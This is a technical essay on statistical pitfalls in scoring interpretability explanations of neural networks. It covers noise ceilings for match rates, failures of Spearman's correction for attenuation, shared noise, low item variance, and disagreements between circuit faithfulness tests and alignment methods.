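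Noise inflates some scores. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by an average of 20.6 points on the tenth of questions where the meaningless text did the most harm. Noise alone would have produced a drop of 10.6 points, because questions with unlucky runs tend to end up in that tenth. When they used half of the runs to choose the questions and the other half to measure the drop, it was 12.0 points. A study of the prompts on which a circuit fails worst would need the same precaution.

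Scores can have a precise average but low reliability, as in the earlier invented circuit with the same true score on every prompt. Dang and Xiao (2026), in *Upfront design beats post hoc reliability fixes*, note that psychological tasks often produce robust group effects but unreliable individual scores. In such cases, the average needs no correction, but the correlation across items has a very low ceiling.

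Reliability also depends on how much the items differ. Luck Lab's *Why experimentalists should ignore reliability and focus on precision* compares two hypothetical researchers, a careful one who tests everyone at the same time of day and after the same amount of sleep, and a sloppy one who doesn't. The sloppy researcher gets the higher reliability, because the uncontrolled conditions add to the differences between people. In the same way, mixing easy and hard prompts can raise the reliability of a circuit's scores without making any single score more precise.

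### The ceiling on match rates

Interchange intervention accuracy is a share of matching answers, not a correlation, so √ρ is not its ceiling. Suppose that after a certain swap the network answers "Yes" with probability p, and the researcher records one randomly drawn answer. The explanation has to predict either "Yes" or "No". The best it can do is to predict the likelier answer, which matches in this share of runs:

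$$\text{ceiling} = \max(p,\,1-p)$$

It is tempting to use the agreement between two runs as the ceiling instead. Two runs agree if both give "Yes" or both give "No":

$$\text{agreement} = p^2+(1-p)^2$$

Agreement between two runs includes the randomness of both, while a comparison with a fixed prediction includes the randomness of only one run. Agreement is therefore lower than the ceiling, unless the answer is certain or split 50/50, and dividing by it gives a perfect explanation a score above 1.

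| Probability of the likelier answer | Ceiling | Agreement of two runs | Perfect explanation's score after dividing by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 1.21 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Dividing by agreement instead of the ceiling is the counterpart of omitting the square root. It can also make an explanation that falls well short of the ceiling look perfect. At p = 0.80, an IIA of 0.68 is only 85% of the ceiling, but dividing it by agreement gives 1.00.

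The problem remains when there are more than two possible answers. Agreement is then the sum of the squared probabilities, and the ceiling is the largest probability. The sum of squares never exceeds the largest probability, and the two are equal only if all answers with nonzero probability are equally likely.

With two possible answers, researchers could try to recover the ceiling from the agreement by solving for p:

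$$\max(p,\,1-p) = \frac{1+\sqrt{2\times\text{agreement}-1}}{2}$$

An agreement of 0.68 gives 0.80, as it should. But the formula works only if the answer is equally uncertain for every pair of inputs. Suppose the average agreement is 0.75. If every pair has the same uncertainty, the ceiling is 0.85. If the answer is certain for half of the pairs and a coin flip for the other half, the agreement is also 0.75, but the ceiling is only (1.00 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.75. So an average agreement of 0.75 is consistent with any ceiling from 0.75 to 0.85.

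Estimating the ceiling separately for each pair is better, but counting how often the most common answer appears overestimates it when there are few runs. In five coin flips, the most common answer makes up 69% of the results on average, although its true probability is 50%. Researchers can avoid this by finding the most common answer in some of the runs and counting how often it appears in the others. This estimate is slightly too low on average, because the most common answer in a few runs is sometimes not the most common overall. If the more common of two answers has a probability of 0.80, choosing the answer from five runs gives an average estimate of 0.77.

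If researchers can read the probabilities from the network, the ceiling is the probability of the more likely answer, averaged over all pairs. If they record the network's top answer, the ceiling for this kind of noise is 1, so no division is necessary.

Agreement between runs of the model is a sensible reference if the explanation's answers are also random. Suppose a circuit and the full model each answer "Yes" with probability 0.80. Answers drawn independently from each match in 68% of cases, the same rate as two runs of the model, so dividing by the agreement between runs gives the circuit a score of 1. But 68% is not an upper limit, because a circuit that always answered "Yes" would match the model in 80% of cases, although it would misrepresent the model's uncertainty.

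### What neuroscience learned about estimating ceilings

Neuroscientists have used noise ceilings for about twenty years to evaluate models of brain activity. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) defines the ceiling as the expected performance of the true model on noisy test data. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity, and the same stimulus produces a different reading each time.

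They compared the split-half method with a simulation. The simulation estimates the variance of the true responses and of the noise, generates many artificial data sets with these variances, and calculates how well the true responses predict the noisy ones. They also derived a formula that gives the same answer directly from the variances. The formula gave results similar to the split-half method when they estimated the noise from the differences between repeated runs.

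Their definition assumes unlimited training data, so it accounts only for noise in the test. This matters for learned alignments because a search with limited training examples might find slightly wrong directions even if the explanation is right. The score would then stay below the ceiling, and dividing by the ceiling wouldn't correct for the shortfall.

In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) derived formulas for four of five common estimators and tested all five on simulated data with a known ceiling and on real recordings. Trials, each a single presentation of all the stimuli, may come from the same person or from different people. The results depend on whether the true responses are the same in every trial.

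| Estimator | If true responses are the same in every trial | If they differ between trials |
|---|---|---|
| *For the average of all trials:* | | |
| Split halves with Spearman–Brown and a square root | Accurate | Too low |
| Signal variance from the differences between trials | Accurate | Too low |
| *For a single trial:* | | |
| Correlation of one trial with the average of the others | Too low, but improves with more trials | Too low, even with unlimited trials |
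| Correlation of one trial with the average of all, including itself | Usually too high, but improves with more trials | Too high with few trials, too low with many |
| Linear prediction of one trial from the others | Usually too low | Usually too low |

Correlating one trial with the average of the others underestimates the noise ceiling, even if all trials have the same true responses. For example, suppose each of five trials has a reliability of 0.50, so that the ceiling for a single trial is √0.50 = 0.71. The average of four trials is still noisy, with a reliability of 0.80, so its correlation with the fifth is only 0.71 × √0.80 = 0.63. If the average also includes the fifth trial, that trial's noise is on both sides of the comparison, and the correlation rises to 0.77, which is above the true ceiling.

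This bracket no longer works if the true responses differ between trials, because both correlations can then be too low. For example, different people's brains respond differently to the same film. A model that predicts each person's responses separately can account for these differences, but most of the estimators treat them as noise.

Linear prediction can adapt to such differences, but it needs a lot of data. Researchers often extrapolate its results to an unlimited number of trials using a curve that levels off quickly, which also makes the ceiling too low. Maier and colleagues suggest this may be why so many published models score above ceilings estimated with this method.

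The estimators can also put the ceiling too high. All five do so when the trials share noise, because they count that noise as part of the true response. The two estimators for averaged trials can also do so when there are few stimuli and the true ceiling is low, because researchers replace negative estimates with zero but keep the ones that are too high by chance.

The evidence from real brains is less direct than that from simulations because nobody knows the true ceilings of the data. Maier and colleagues used two data sets of repeated recordings of one person looking at images, and recordings of 16 people watching an episode of *Sherlock*. The estimators behaved roughly as the formulas predicted, but several simulations with different true ceilings could reproduce the same curves.

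### Different prompts as trials

Prompts with different wordings are more like different people than repeated recordings of one person. A network's true response can differ between wordings, and these differences recur each time the prompts are run. If researchers treat wordings as repeated trials, the usual estimators will count these differences as noise and underestimate the ceiling for explanations that take wording into account.

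The invented circuit from the discussion of replicates can show by how much. Its scores varied across combinations of names and objects, with a variance of 0.5 that held in every wording, 0.3 that was specific to each wording, and 0.2 from the choice of donor prompt. Suppose a researcher averages over n wordings and uses a new donor for each. The true ceiling counts everything except the donor variance as repeatable, while the split-half method counts only what the wordings have in common:

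$$\text{true ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5+0.3/n}{0.5+0.3/n+0.2/n}} \qquad\qquad \text{split-half estimate} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.3/n+0.2/n}}$$

| Number of wordings | True ceiling | Split-half estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The gap shrinks as the number of wordings grows, as Maier and colleagues found for brain recordings. If the researcher instead reads exact outputs and uses the same donors every time, there is no noise and the true ceiling is 1. With four wordings, the split-half estimate is still only 0.93, and the whole difference comes from real behaviour.

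The appropriate ceiling depends on what the explanation predicts. An explanation that makes a separate prediction for each wording should be able to reach the true ceiling, while one that makes the same prediction for every wording can reach only the split-half estimate, which is lower. Dividing by the split-half estimate shows how well the second explanation describes what the wordings have in common, but hides that it misses real differences between them.

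For brain recordings, when only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the score divided by the lower bound, with a maximum of 1. With four wordings and an observed correlation of 0.70, the interval would be 0.70 to 0.78. This includes 0.73, the score relative to the true ceiling.

Researchers who study networks can often narrow this interval. In the *Sherlock* recordings, each person watched the episode once, so it's hard to separate lasting differences between people from noise. With a network, researchers can keep the wording fixed and repeat the measurement with many donors or sampled answers. The variation within a wording is then noise, and the remaining variation between wordings is real. Researchers can use these two variances to calculate separate ceilings for wording-specific and general predictions,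 then compare each explanation with the ceiling that matches its claim.

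## How the correction for attenuation fails

The correction assumes that the reliabilities are known exactly, but researchers have to estimate them from noisy data. *Standard Formulation*, which discusses measurement error in causal models, calls the correction problematic because this assumption "is never true". Even with accurate reliabilities, the correction can fail if two measurements share noise or the items hardly differ.

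### Corrected correlations above 1

A true correlation can't exceed 1, but a corrected one does whenever the observed correlation is higher than the estimated ceiling. For example, if two measurements correlate at 0.50 and have estimated reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.50, the corrected correlation is 0.50 / √0.20 = 1.12.

Karl Pearson objected to Spearman's formula for this reason in 1904, the year Spearman published it. In 1997, Zimmerman and Williams showed by simulation that corrected correlations can exceed 1 and vary widely. Eric Charles argued in 2005 that most criticisms of the correction came from the lack of a sound way to calculate its uncertainty. The review *Correction for attenuation* also says that many people worry about values above 1 but few have written about inference.

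Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, advises reporting such values as 1.0. This removes the impossible number, but a simulation by Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, shows that most of the problem remains. They studied tasks such as the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour. The score is how much longer people take when the word and colour conflict. Across 24 such tasks, the noise between trials was about eight times as large as the true differences between people.

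In one example with realistic noise, a true correlation of 0.78 between two tasks appeared as 0.33, which implies reliabilities of about 0.42. Rouder and colleagues then simulated many studies with a true correlation of 0.80 and corrected each result. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and 10.1% of them were above 1. Capping the values at 1 would change 1.72 to 1.00 but leave 0.38 unchanged, even though 0.38 is further from 0.80 than 1.00 is.

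Sampling error alone can produce a corrected value above 1. A perfect explanation has a true correlation of 1 with the network's behaviour, so roughly half of its corrected values would fall above 1. If researchers cap each value at 1 and then average over several perfect explanations, the average will be too low. It's better to report the uncapped value with an interval that includes the uncertainty in the reliability estimate. If the whole interval lies above 1, sampling error is an unlikely cause, and one of the correction's assumptions is probably wrong.

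### Dividing by an estimate close to zero

The correction produces its most extreme values when an estimated reliability is close to zero. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100 (50,000 training images in 100 classes) and calculated two difficulty scores for each image. EL2N measures the size of the network's prediction error early in training, and dynamic uncertainty measures how much the probability of the correct class fluctuates during training. Both scores change when researchers retrain the network from a different random seed.

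Within each class of about 500 images, Li and Ni averaged each score over two seeds, correlated the two averages and applied Spearman's correction. The corrected correlation was above 1 in magnitude in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

They estimated each reliability by comparing two kinds of variation:

$$\hat\rho = 1-\frac{\text{MSW}}{\text{MSB}}$$

MSW measures how much repeated measurements of the same item disagree. MSB measures how much the items' averages differ, scaled so that the two are equal on average if all items have the same true value. If the true values differ only slightly, sampling error can make MSW larger than MSB, which makes the reliability estimate negative. With 50 items, three measurements per item and a true reliability of 0.20 for the average of the three, this happens about 19% of the time.

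In the CIFAR-100 classes, the reliability estimates went as low as −0.06. Because a negative number has no real square root, Li and Ni replaced any product of reliabilities below one billionth with one billionth. Dividing by the square root of that number multiplies a correlation by about 31,600, so a class with an observed correlation of 0.76 would get a corrected value of about 24,000. The largest corrected value therefore probably depends on this arbitrary floor.

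Some of the reliabilities may also be too low because a seed can shift the scores of an entire class, for example if the network learns that class unusually late. The formula counts this shift as disagreement between measurements of the same image. But adding the same amount to every image's score doesn't change a correlation, so the correction compensates for noise that didn't lower the correlation.

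Suppose the true values have a variance of 1 and each of two runs adds independent noise with a variance of 0.5. The average of the runs has a reliability of 0.80, and a perfect explanation correlates with it at 0.89. If one run is also 1.5 higher on every item, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.35, and the corrected correlation becomes 0.89 / √0.35 = 1.51. Such shifts don't affect split-half correlations, so a large gap between the split-half estimate of reliability and the formula's would reveal the problem. Li and Ni remove shared shifts when they report a score's reliability, but their correction uses the simpler formula because the correction's statistical test requires it.

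Calculating the correlation and the reliabilities from separate seeds prevents an unlucky seed from affecting both the numerator and the denominator. But Li and Ni prove that the corrected correlation then has an infinite mean squared error, even if we count only the cases in which both estimated reliabilities are positive. The mean squared error is the average squared distance from the true correlation over many repetitions of the study.

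The squared corrected correlation contains 1/ρ̂, which grows without limit as the estimated reliability ρ̂ approaches zero. An estimate between 0.01 and 0.02 is rare, but it multiplies the squared correlation by 50 to 100. An estimate between 0.005 and 0.01 is about half as likely and multiplies it by 100 to 200, so it adds about as much to the average. Each further halving adds about the same amount again, and there are infinitely many halvings, so the average is infinite. Using separate seeds makes the observed correlation independent of the estimated reliabilities, but it doesn't keep those estimates away from zero.

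The proof mainly requires that an estimate can fall in any small interval just above zero with a probability at least proportional to the interval's width. It doesn't assume normally distributed noise. The same reasoning applies to an explanation with fixed predictions, where only the reliability of the network's behaviour is in the denominator, because one estimate near zero is enough. Researchers divide explained variance by the reliability itself, so even the average corrected score is infinite.

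A typical corrected correlation may still be fine. The probability of a reliability estimate near zero falls exponentially as the number of items grows, so the problem mainly affects small studies with low reliability. In such studies, the choice of floor can determine the result. In one of Li and Ni's simulations, lowering the floor on each reliability from 0.01 to 0.000001 raised the average squared correction from 3 to 70,000,000.

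Capping the corrected correlation at ±1 keeps the error finite but puts many estimates at exactly those limits. With 50 items, a reliability of 0.20 and a true correlation of 0.40, the capped correction had a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 for no correction.

### A rule that can decline to correct

Li and Ni propose a rule that corrects a correlation only if the data show that both measurements have some reliability:

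1. Calculate MSB/MSW for each measurement.
2. Test each reliability. It passes if this ratio is higher than the value that a measurement with zero reliability would exceed only 10% of the time.
3. If either reliability fails, report the uncorrected correlation and mark it "declined".
4. If both pass, calculate an upper confidence bound for each reliability. Each bound should be at or above the true reliability 90% of the time.
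5. Divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two bounds, and cap the result at ±1.

If the correlation and the reliabilities use different numbers of repetitions, the rule converts the bounds with the Spearman–Brown formula. If the noise depends strongly on an item's average score, the rule also calculates a second bound by resampling the items and uses the larger of the two.

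With 50 items and three repetitions, an estimated reliability has to exceed 0.26 to pass. If the observed correlation is 0.30 and the estimated reliabilities are 0.40 and 0.50, the ordinary correction gives 0.67. The rule instead uses the upper bounds on the reliabilities, 0.57 and 0.64, and gives 0.50. If one of the estimates had been 0.20, it would not have passed, and the rule would have reported the uncorrected 0.30. In a study of this size, the rule multiplies a correlation by at most 2.12.

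Li and Ni tested the rule on simulated data with a known true correlation. In the following settings, each item had three repetitions, and their average had a reliability of 0.20 for both measurements. The middle three columns give the mean squared error.

| Items | True correlation | No correction | Ordinary correction, capped | Li and Ni's rule | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 87% |
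| 50 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 86% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 12% |

With 50 items, each reliability passes the test about 36% of the time, and both pass in 13% of runs. The rule gains nothing here, although it avoids the large errors of the ordinary correction. With 500 items, the rule usually applies the correction, and the squared error falls from 0.105 to 0.048. The typical error is then still 0.22, which is large for a true correlation of 0.40.

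Without a correction, adding items hardly reduces the error. Noise lowers the observed correlation to 0.08 on average when the true correlation is 0.40, so the squared error would be about 0.10 even with unlimited items. Rouder and colleagues warn that a study with many people and few trials per person can therefore produce a precise but badly biased estimate.

Declining to correct can also greatly understate the true correlation. When the true correlation is 0.80, the uncorrected value averages only about 0.16, and the rule reports an uncorrected value in 86% of runs. This is a serious drawback for testing explanations, because a good explanation should have a high true correlation. A competing method that chose a minimum reliability by simulation had a smaller error in this case, 0.29 compared with 0.42 for the rule. But when the true correlation was zero, its error was 0.19, compared with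 0.03 for the rule.

The test in the second step matters most at low reliability. With 20 items and a reliability of 0.10, omitting it raised the error from 0.185 to 0.471. With 500 items and a reliability of 0.20, omitting the test did not raise the error, but replacing the upper bounds with the estimates raised it from 0.046 to 0.063.

The test also means that a small change in the estimated reliabilities can cause a large change in the result. In the example with 50 items and an observed correlation of 0.30, the correlation would stay at 0.30 if both reliabilities were estimated at 0.26, but would rise to 0.63 if both were estimated at 0.27. Readers can judge such a result only if researchers also report the observed correlation and both reliabilities.

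A corrected value can be possible and still be inaccurate. In the CIFAR-100 demonstration, Li and Ni used a looser test, and the rule gave no result for only three classes. With about 500 images per class, the upper bounds are at most about 0.06 above the estimated reliabilities, so many of the other 97 results may have been above 1 before the rule capped them. Li and Ni don't offer these results as corrected estimates, because the results came from the same two seeds as the reliabilities. An interval would show the uncertainty better than a single value, but at a reliability of 0.20, a Fieller-type interval had an average width of about 1.9 on a scale from −1 to 1.

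### When two measurements share noise

The correction assumes that the noise in one measurement is unrelated to the noise in the other. The derivation in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* states this directly, since it allows only the true values to be correlated. But if both measurements come from the same run, an unusual seed or donor prompt can affect both. If their noise correlates at r<sub>noise</sub>, the observed correlation is

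$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\rho_y}+r_{\text{noise}}\sqrt{(1-\rho_x)(1-\rho_y)}$$

and dividing by √(ρ<sub>x</sub>ρ<sub>y</sub>) gives

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r_{\text{true}}+r_{\text{noise}}\sqrt{\frac{(1-\rho_x)(1-\rho_y)}{\rho_x\rho_y}}$$

The correction restores the true correlation's contribution to its full size, but it also enlarges the contribution of shared noise. Suppose the true correlation is 0.70, both reliabilities are 0.67 and the noise in the two measures correlates at 0.30. The observed correlation is 0.57, of which 0.10 comes from shared noise. The corrected correlation is 0.85, of which 0.15 comes from shared noise. The lower the reliabilities, the more the correction enlarges the noise contribution.

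Li and Ni obtained the same increase of 0.15 in a simulation with these values. When the noise correlated at 0.60, the increase was 0.29. The increase halved each time they doubled the number of seeds, because averaging reduces the noise. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation* shows more generally that measurement error can raise a correlation as well as lower it, and that the correction needs an additional term when errors are correlated.

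In the CIFAR-100 data, the noise in the two difficulty scores correlated at 0.28 when both scores came from the same seed. To avoid this shared noise, Li and Ni took EL2N from one seed, dynamic uncertainty from another and the reliabilities from two more. Across all 50,000 images, their rule raised the observed correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. When they took both difficulty scores from the same seeds, the corrected correlation was 0.94. The formula above predicts that shared noise would add about 0.05, so it can explain most of the 0.06 difference.

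Across the 12 ways to assign the four seeds to these roles, the ordinary correction gave values between 0.89 and 0.98. These values agree fairly well, but they don't prove that the correction is accurate, because nobody knows the true correlation.

Shared noise can also lower a correlation. Li and Ni simulated moving objects, added noise to each observed position, and tested whether consecutive steps tended to go in the same direction. If a position appears too far to the right, the step that ends there looks too far to the right and the next step looks too far to the left. The steps therefore seem to reverse direction even when they don't. Correlating steps from a single recording gave an average error of 0.44. Taking the two steps from independent recordings and then correcting for attenuation reduced the average error to 0.0007.

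Circuit experiments can have the same problem. Suppose a researcher adds component A to a circuit, measures the gain, then adds component B and measures the further gain. Any noise in the measurement with A alone that raises the first gain lowers the second by the same amount. The two gains will appear to trade off across prompts unless the researcher measures the intermediate circuit separately for each gain.

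A fixed causal model makes its predictions without using the measured runs, so its errors can't be related to the noise in those runs. But a learned alignment can fit the noise if researchers score it on the runs they used to find it. For example, a linear predictor with 40 adjustable numbers and no real relation to the effects on 400 prompts will explain about 10% of their variance on the data used to fit it, which is a correlation of about 0.32. If the effects have a reliability of 0.50, the correction raises this to 0.45.

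Li and Ni compared the internal features of three image classifiers trained from different seeds. The tenth feature of one network need not mean the same as the tenth feature of another, and before alignment, features in matching positions correlated at just 0.003. They then found the rotation that best matched the networks' features on half of the test images and measured the correlations on the other half, which gave 0.813. Because the rotation was fitted without these images, the improvement can't come from fitting their noise. A learned alignment between a causal model and a network needs the same test, with new prompts and new donors.

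### When the items hardly differ

Reliability depends on how much the items differ, so it can be low even when the noise is small. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain that two groups of researchers use the word in conflicting ways. Experimenters call an effect reliable if most people show it and new studies find it again, while researchers who study individual differences call a measure reliable if it ranks people consistently. An effect that is nearly the same in everyone meets the first definition but not the second.

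Hedge and colleagues tested students on seven well-known tasks and again three weeks later. According to Rouder and colleagues, the reliabilities for popular tasks ranged from only 0.2 to 0.7. Yet the Stroop effect, which Hedge and colleagues tested, had replicated in every attempt in a project that repeated experiments in many laboratories.

*Clarifying the reliability paradox* warns that low reliability also shrinks measured differences between groups. In networks, this applies to standardized differences between two groups of prompts.

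The following table compares two invented networks that differ only in how much an intervention's true effects vary across 400 prompts. In both networks, the intervention lowers the logit difference by 1.00 on average, the noise in each prompt's measured effect has a standard deviation of 0.20, and the explanation's predictions correlate at 0.60 with the true effects.

| | Uniform network | Varied network |
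|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true effects, in logits | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Reliability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Expected observed correlation | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Correction multiplies the correlation by | 4.1 | 1.05 |
| Typical prediction error after the best rescaling, in logits | 0.04 | 0.48 |

The correction would return 0.60 for both networks if the reliabilities were known exactly. This value correctly measures how closely predictions and true effects vary together, but it does not reflect the explanation's typical error, which is twelve times as large in the varied network.

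The correction also inflates scores more for networks with uniform behaviour when researchers try many explanations and report the best. Suppose they test 20 worthless explanations on each network. The highest observed correlation will be about 0.09 by chance. Correcting it gives 0.10 for the varied network but 0.39 for the uniform one. The correction would also inflate a small correlation caused by shared noise more on the uniform network.

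The simplest explanation of the uniform network predicts a drop of 1.00 on every prompt and would typically be wrong by only 0.05 logits. Its correlation with the measured effects is still undefined, because its predictions don't vary. Researchers can detect this problem by reporting the standard deviation of the true effects and the prediction error in logits next to the correlation.

Li and Ni, for example, asked language models multiple-choice science questions with 32 combinations of wording, answer order and number of worked examples. The average accuracy of SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-1.5B each varied by about 4 percentage points across these combinations. But with a single combination, the reliability of the differences between questions was 0.04 for SmolLM2 and 0.58 for Qwen. SmolLM2 was right on 25% of questions, the rate expected from random guessing, so hardly any questions were consistently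 easier for it than others.

Selecting prompts can also reduce the differences between them, a problem known as restriction of range. Suppose an explanation's predictions have a true correlation of 0.80 with the effects across all prompts. A researcher keeps only prompts with similar predicted effects, which halves the spread of the predictions but leaves the explanation's errors as large as before. The true correlation among the remaining prompts is 0.55. Correcting for noise can at best recover this 0.55, because noise didn't cause the drop from 0.80.

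A filter that keeps only correctly answered prompts can have a similar effect if those prompts are more alike. Researchers who filter should therefore report the spread of effects before and after filtering, and estimate reliability on the same prompts they use to compute the correlation.

### What the corrected value estimates

Defenders of the correction say it estimates the relation between the true values, which is often what researchers want to know. Schumacker summarizes a 1996 paper by Paul Muchinsky that makes this case with several restrictions. The correction can help researchers tell whether a low correlation comes from measurement error or a weak relation. But it doesn't improve the measurements or their predictive power, and it can't replace precise measurement. Muchinsky also warned against comparing corrected and uncorrected correlations directly or using corrected ones to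 test hypotheses.

Suppose a fixed explanation has a true correlation of 0.80 with a network's behaviour, and two studies each test it on 100 prompts. One measures the behaviour with a reliability of 0.95 and the other with a reliability of 0.10. Even if both reliabilities are known exactly, the results have very different uncertainty:

| Reliability | Expected observed correlation | Expected corrected correlation | Approximate 95% margin |
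|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.80 | ±0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.80 | ±0.58 |

Both studies estimate the same relation, but the second provides little evidence about how strong it is. The explanation's predictions would still correlate at only about 0.25 with one new measurement per prompt taken by the second method. The corrected value of 0.80 estimates what the correlation would be if the researcher could average away all the noise.

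If swapping activations causes the same side effects on every run, an explanation that predicts those side effects can reach a corrected correlation of 1 without describing how the network normally works.

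## Comparing explanations across models and tasks

Two circuits for the same task in the same network share a full model, an empty circuit and a task accuracy, so the correction divides both scores by the same positive number and can't change their order. If the test ranks the wrong circuit higher, the corrected scores will too. Comparisons between networks or tasks have the same problem, and researchers must also decide whether one correction suits both scores.

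### When the test favours the worse circuit

In 2024, Miller and colleagues listed six choices that define a circuit test:

- how finely it divides the network;
- whether it replaces components, connections or whole paths;
- which values it inserts;
- at which token positions it inserts them;
- whether it removes information or restores it;
- whether it changes the circuit or everything outside it.

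No two of the seven earlier studies reviewed made all six choices in the same way. Under some combinations of choices, the circuit for the recipient task scored above 100% or below 0% on individual prompts. The circuit's score also depended on apparently minor settings. It rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean replacement values, and it was higher for one order of the two names than for the other.

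The tests can give different results without either being wrong. Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers that a compiler had built from a known program. One of them calculates, at each position in a text, what proportion of the characters so far are "x". It uses one of its connections only for information about position, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so a circuit without the connection still works, but zero replacement deletes the information, so the circuit needs the connection. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the true circuit but had searched for circuits with resampling, and their three search methods seemed to perform poorly. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of replacement to define the true circuit and to search for it, and had every method search for connections, all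 three recovered the circuit perfectly.

Two circuit scores from different types of replacement may therefore measure different things. A more serious problem arises if a test meant to measure how well circuits reproduce the model's behaviour ranks two of them in the wrong order. Geng and colleagues measured how often this happens in their comparison of equally large circuits, using 100 prompts for faithfulness and another 100 for behaviour. They measured faithfulness as the KL divergence from the full model's output, and behaviour as the share of answers on which the circuit agreed with the full model or, on the task of completing year spans, the share of valid completions.

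For some of the pairs, Geng and colleagues altered a known circuit by exchanging anywhere from one component to 75% of them. These pairs produced the jump in misranking on the year-span task, from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero replacement, which is slightly worse than chance. The circuits wrongly ranked higher under zero replacement were 26 percentage points worse on average. But zero replacement isn't always the least accurate test. When they compared the known circuit for the recipient task with altered versions of it, mean replacement misranked 33.9% of pairs and zero replacement only 3.9%.

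Other pairs of circuits came from four automated search methods, each run 30 times per task. On four tasks in pretrained language models, the faithfulness test misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of these pairs under ordinary resampling, depending on the search method. Scoring the circuits by logit difference or probability difference instead of KL divergence gave similar overall misranking rates.

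Some of these misrankings may be sampling noise. The wrongly preferred circuits were only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points worse on average, which is one or two prompts out of 100. Noise is less likely to explain the results with zero replacement. Among the altered circuits in language models, 65% of the misranked pairs under zero replacement differed by at least five points, compared with 12% under resampling.

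Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour under resampling, which gives resampling an advantage over the other types. The 53.4% shows that zero replacement and resampling disagree about these circuits, but not which is right. In ten small networks with built-in mechanisms, the circuits known to be correct agreed with the full networks on 97% to 100% of answers under resampling, so resampling at least gives correct circuits high scores.

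Geng and colleagues reversed 96 of 100 persistent misrankings by restoring some of the full model's signals. In 60 of these cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough. Because their search could try up to 50 combinations per case, the experiment shows that a small change in a circuit's surroundings can reverse a ranking, but not how often the surroundings are the main cause of a misranking. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily it can reverse any ranking.

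### Alignments that fit any network

For interchange interventions, researchers similarly have to choose how flexible the alignment may be. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under a few assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it if the alignment can be any reversible function. The most important assumptions are that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activations that produce it. The proof guarantees that a perfect alignment exists, but not that researchers could learn it from a limited number of examples. Constructing it requires complete knowledge of the network.

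In practice, researchers can often learn an alignment that works on similar inputs, as the near-perfect scores on networks with random weights showed. The choice of alignment can also change where a variable seems to be stored. In the small network that compares pairs of vectors, IIA with a rotation dropped substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer stores its intermediate results there in an easily accessible form. With a non-linear alignment, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer.

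Comparing networks by IIA alone can also be misleading. The two smallest Pythia models score lower after training than with random weights, which would imply that the explanation describes the untrained networks better. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late training may compress the models' activations, making them harder for the alignment to separate.

Using only rotations makes the comparison fairer but doesn't make all networks equally easy to fit. By the count used earlier, a rotation has 16.8 million parameters in LLaMA-7B but only 0.6 million in GPT-2 Small, whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions. It therefore helps to score the same kind of alignment on a version of each network with random weights. If a large network scores 0.85 with trained weights and 0.70 with random ones, while a small network scores 0.80 and 0.50, the large network's higher score is weaker evidence for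 the explanation. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to balance an alignment's flexibility against its accuracy, and recommend deciding case by case.

### Averages that hide a reversal

Averaging the results of several reasonable tests can hide disagreements between them. Li and Ni's results show this, although they compared the accuracy of language models rather than explanations. They gave the models 2,365 multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark, with four wordings of the instructions and four orders of the answer options. Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but lost by 16.6 points when the prompt contained two. Both differences were statistically significant. Averaging them puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points, even though Llama led without examples and Qwen's lead with two examples was much larger.

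The prompt format caused the reversal. Llama's accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.677 when the solved examples were in the same message as the question. When Li and Ni presented the examples as earlier turns of a conversation and kept the answer options in their original order, its accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.89. Neither more questions nor a correction for noise would have solved this problem, because the format was the same in every repetition.

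Li and Ni therefore treat the number of examples as a protocol, and name a winner only if all protocols agree:

1. For each pair of models and each protocol, they average the difference in accuracy over all wordings and option orders, separately for every question.
2. They calculate a confidence interval for the average difference over all questions. The intervals are wide enough that, with a probability of about 95%, every interval on the benchmark contains the true difference.
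3. If both intervals for a pair lie on the same side of zero, they name a winner. If they lie on opposite sides, they report that the ranking depends on the protocol. If either interval contains zero, they name no winner.

The second step makes the rule cautious. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so two protocols require 210 intervals. Each interval must extend 3.5 standard errors in each direction, instead of the usual 1.96.

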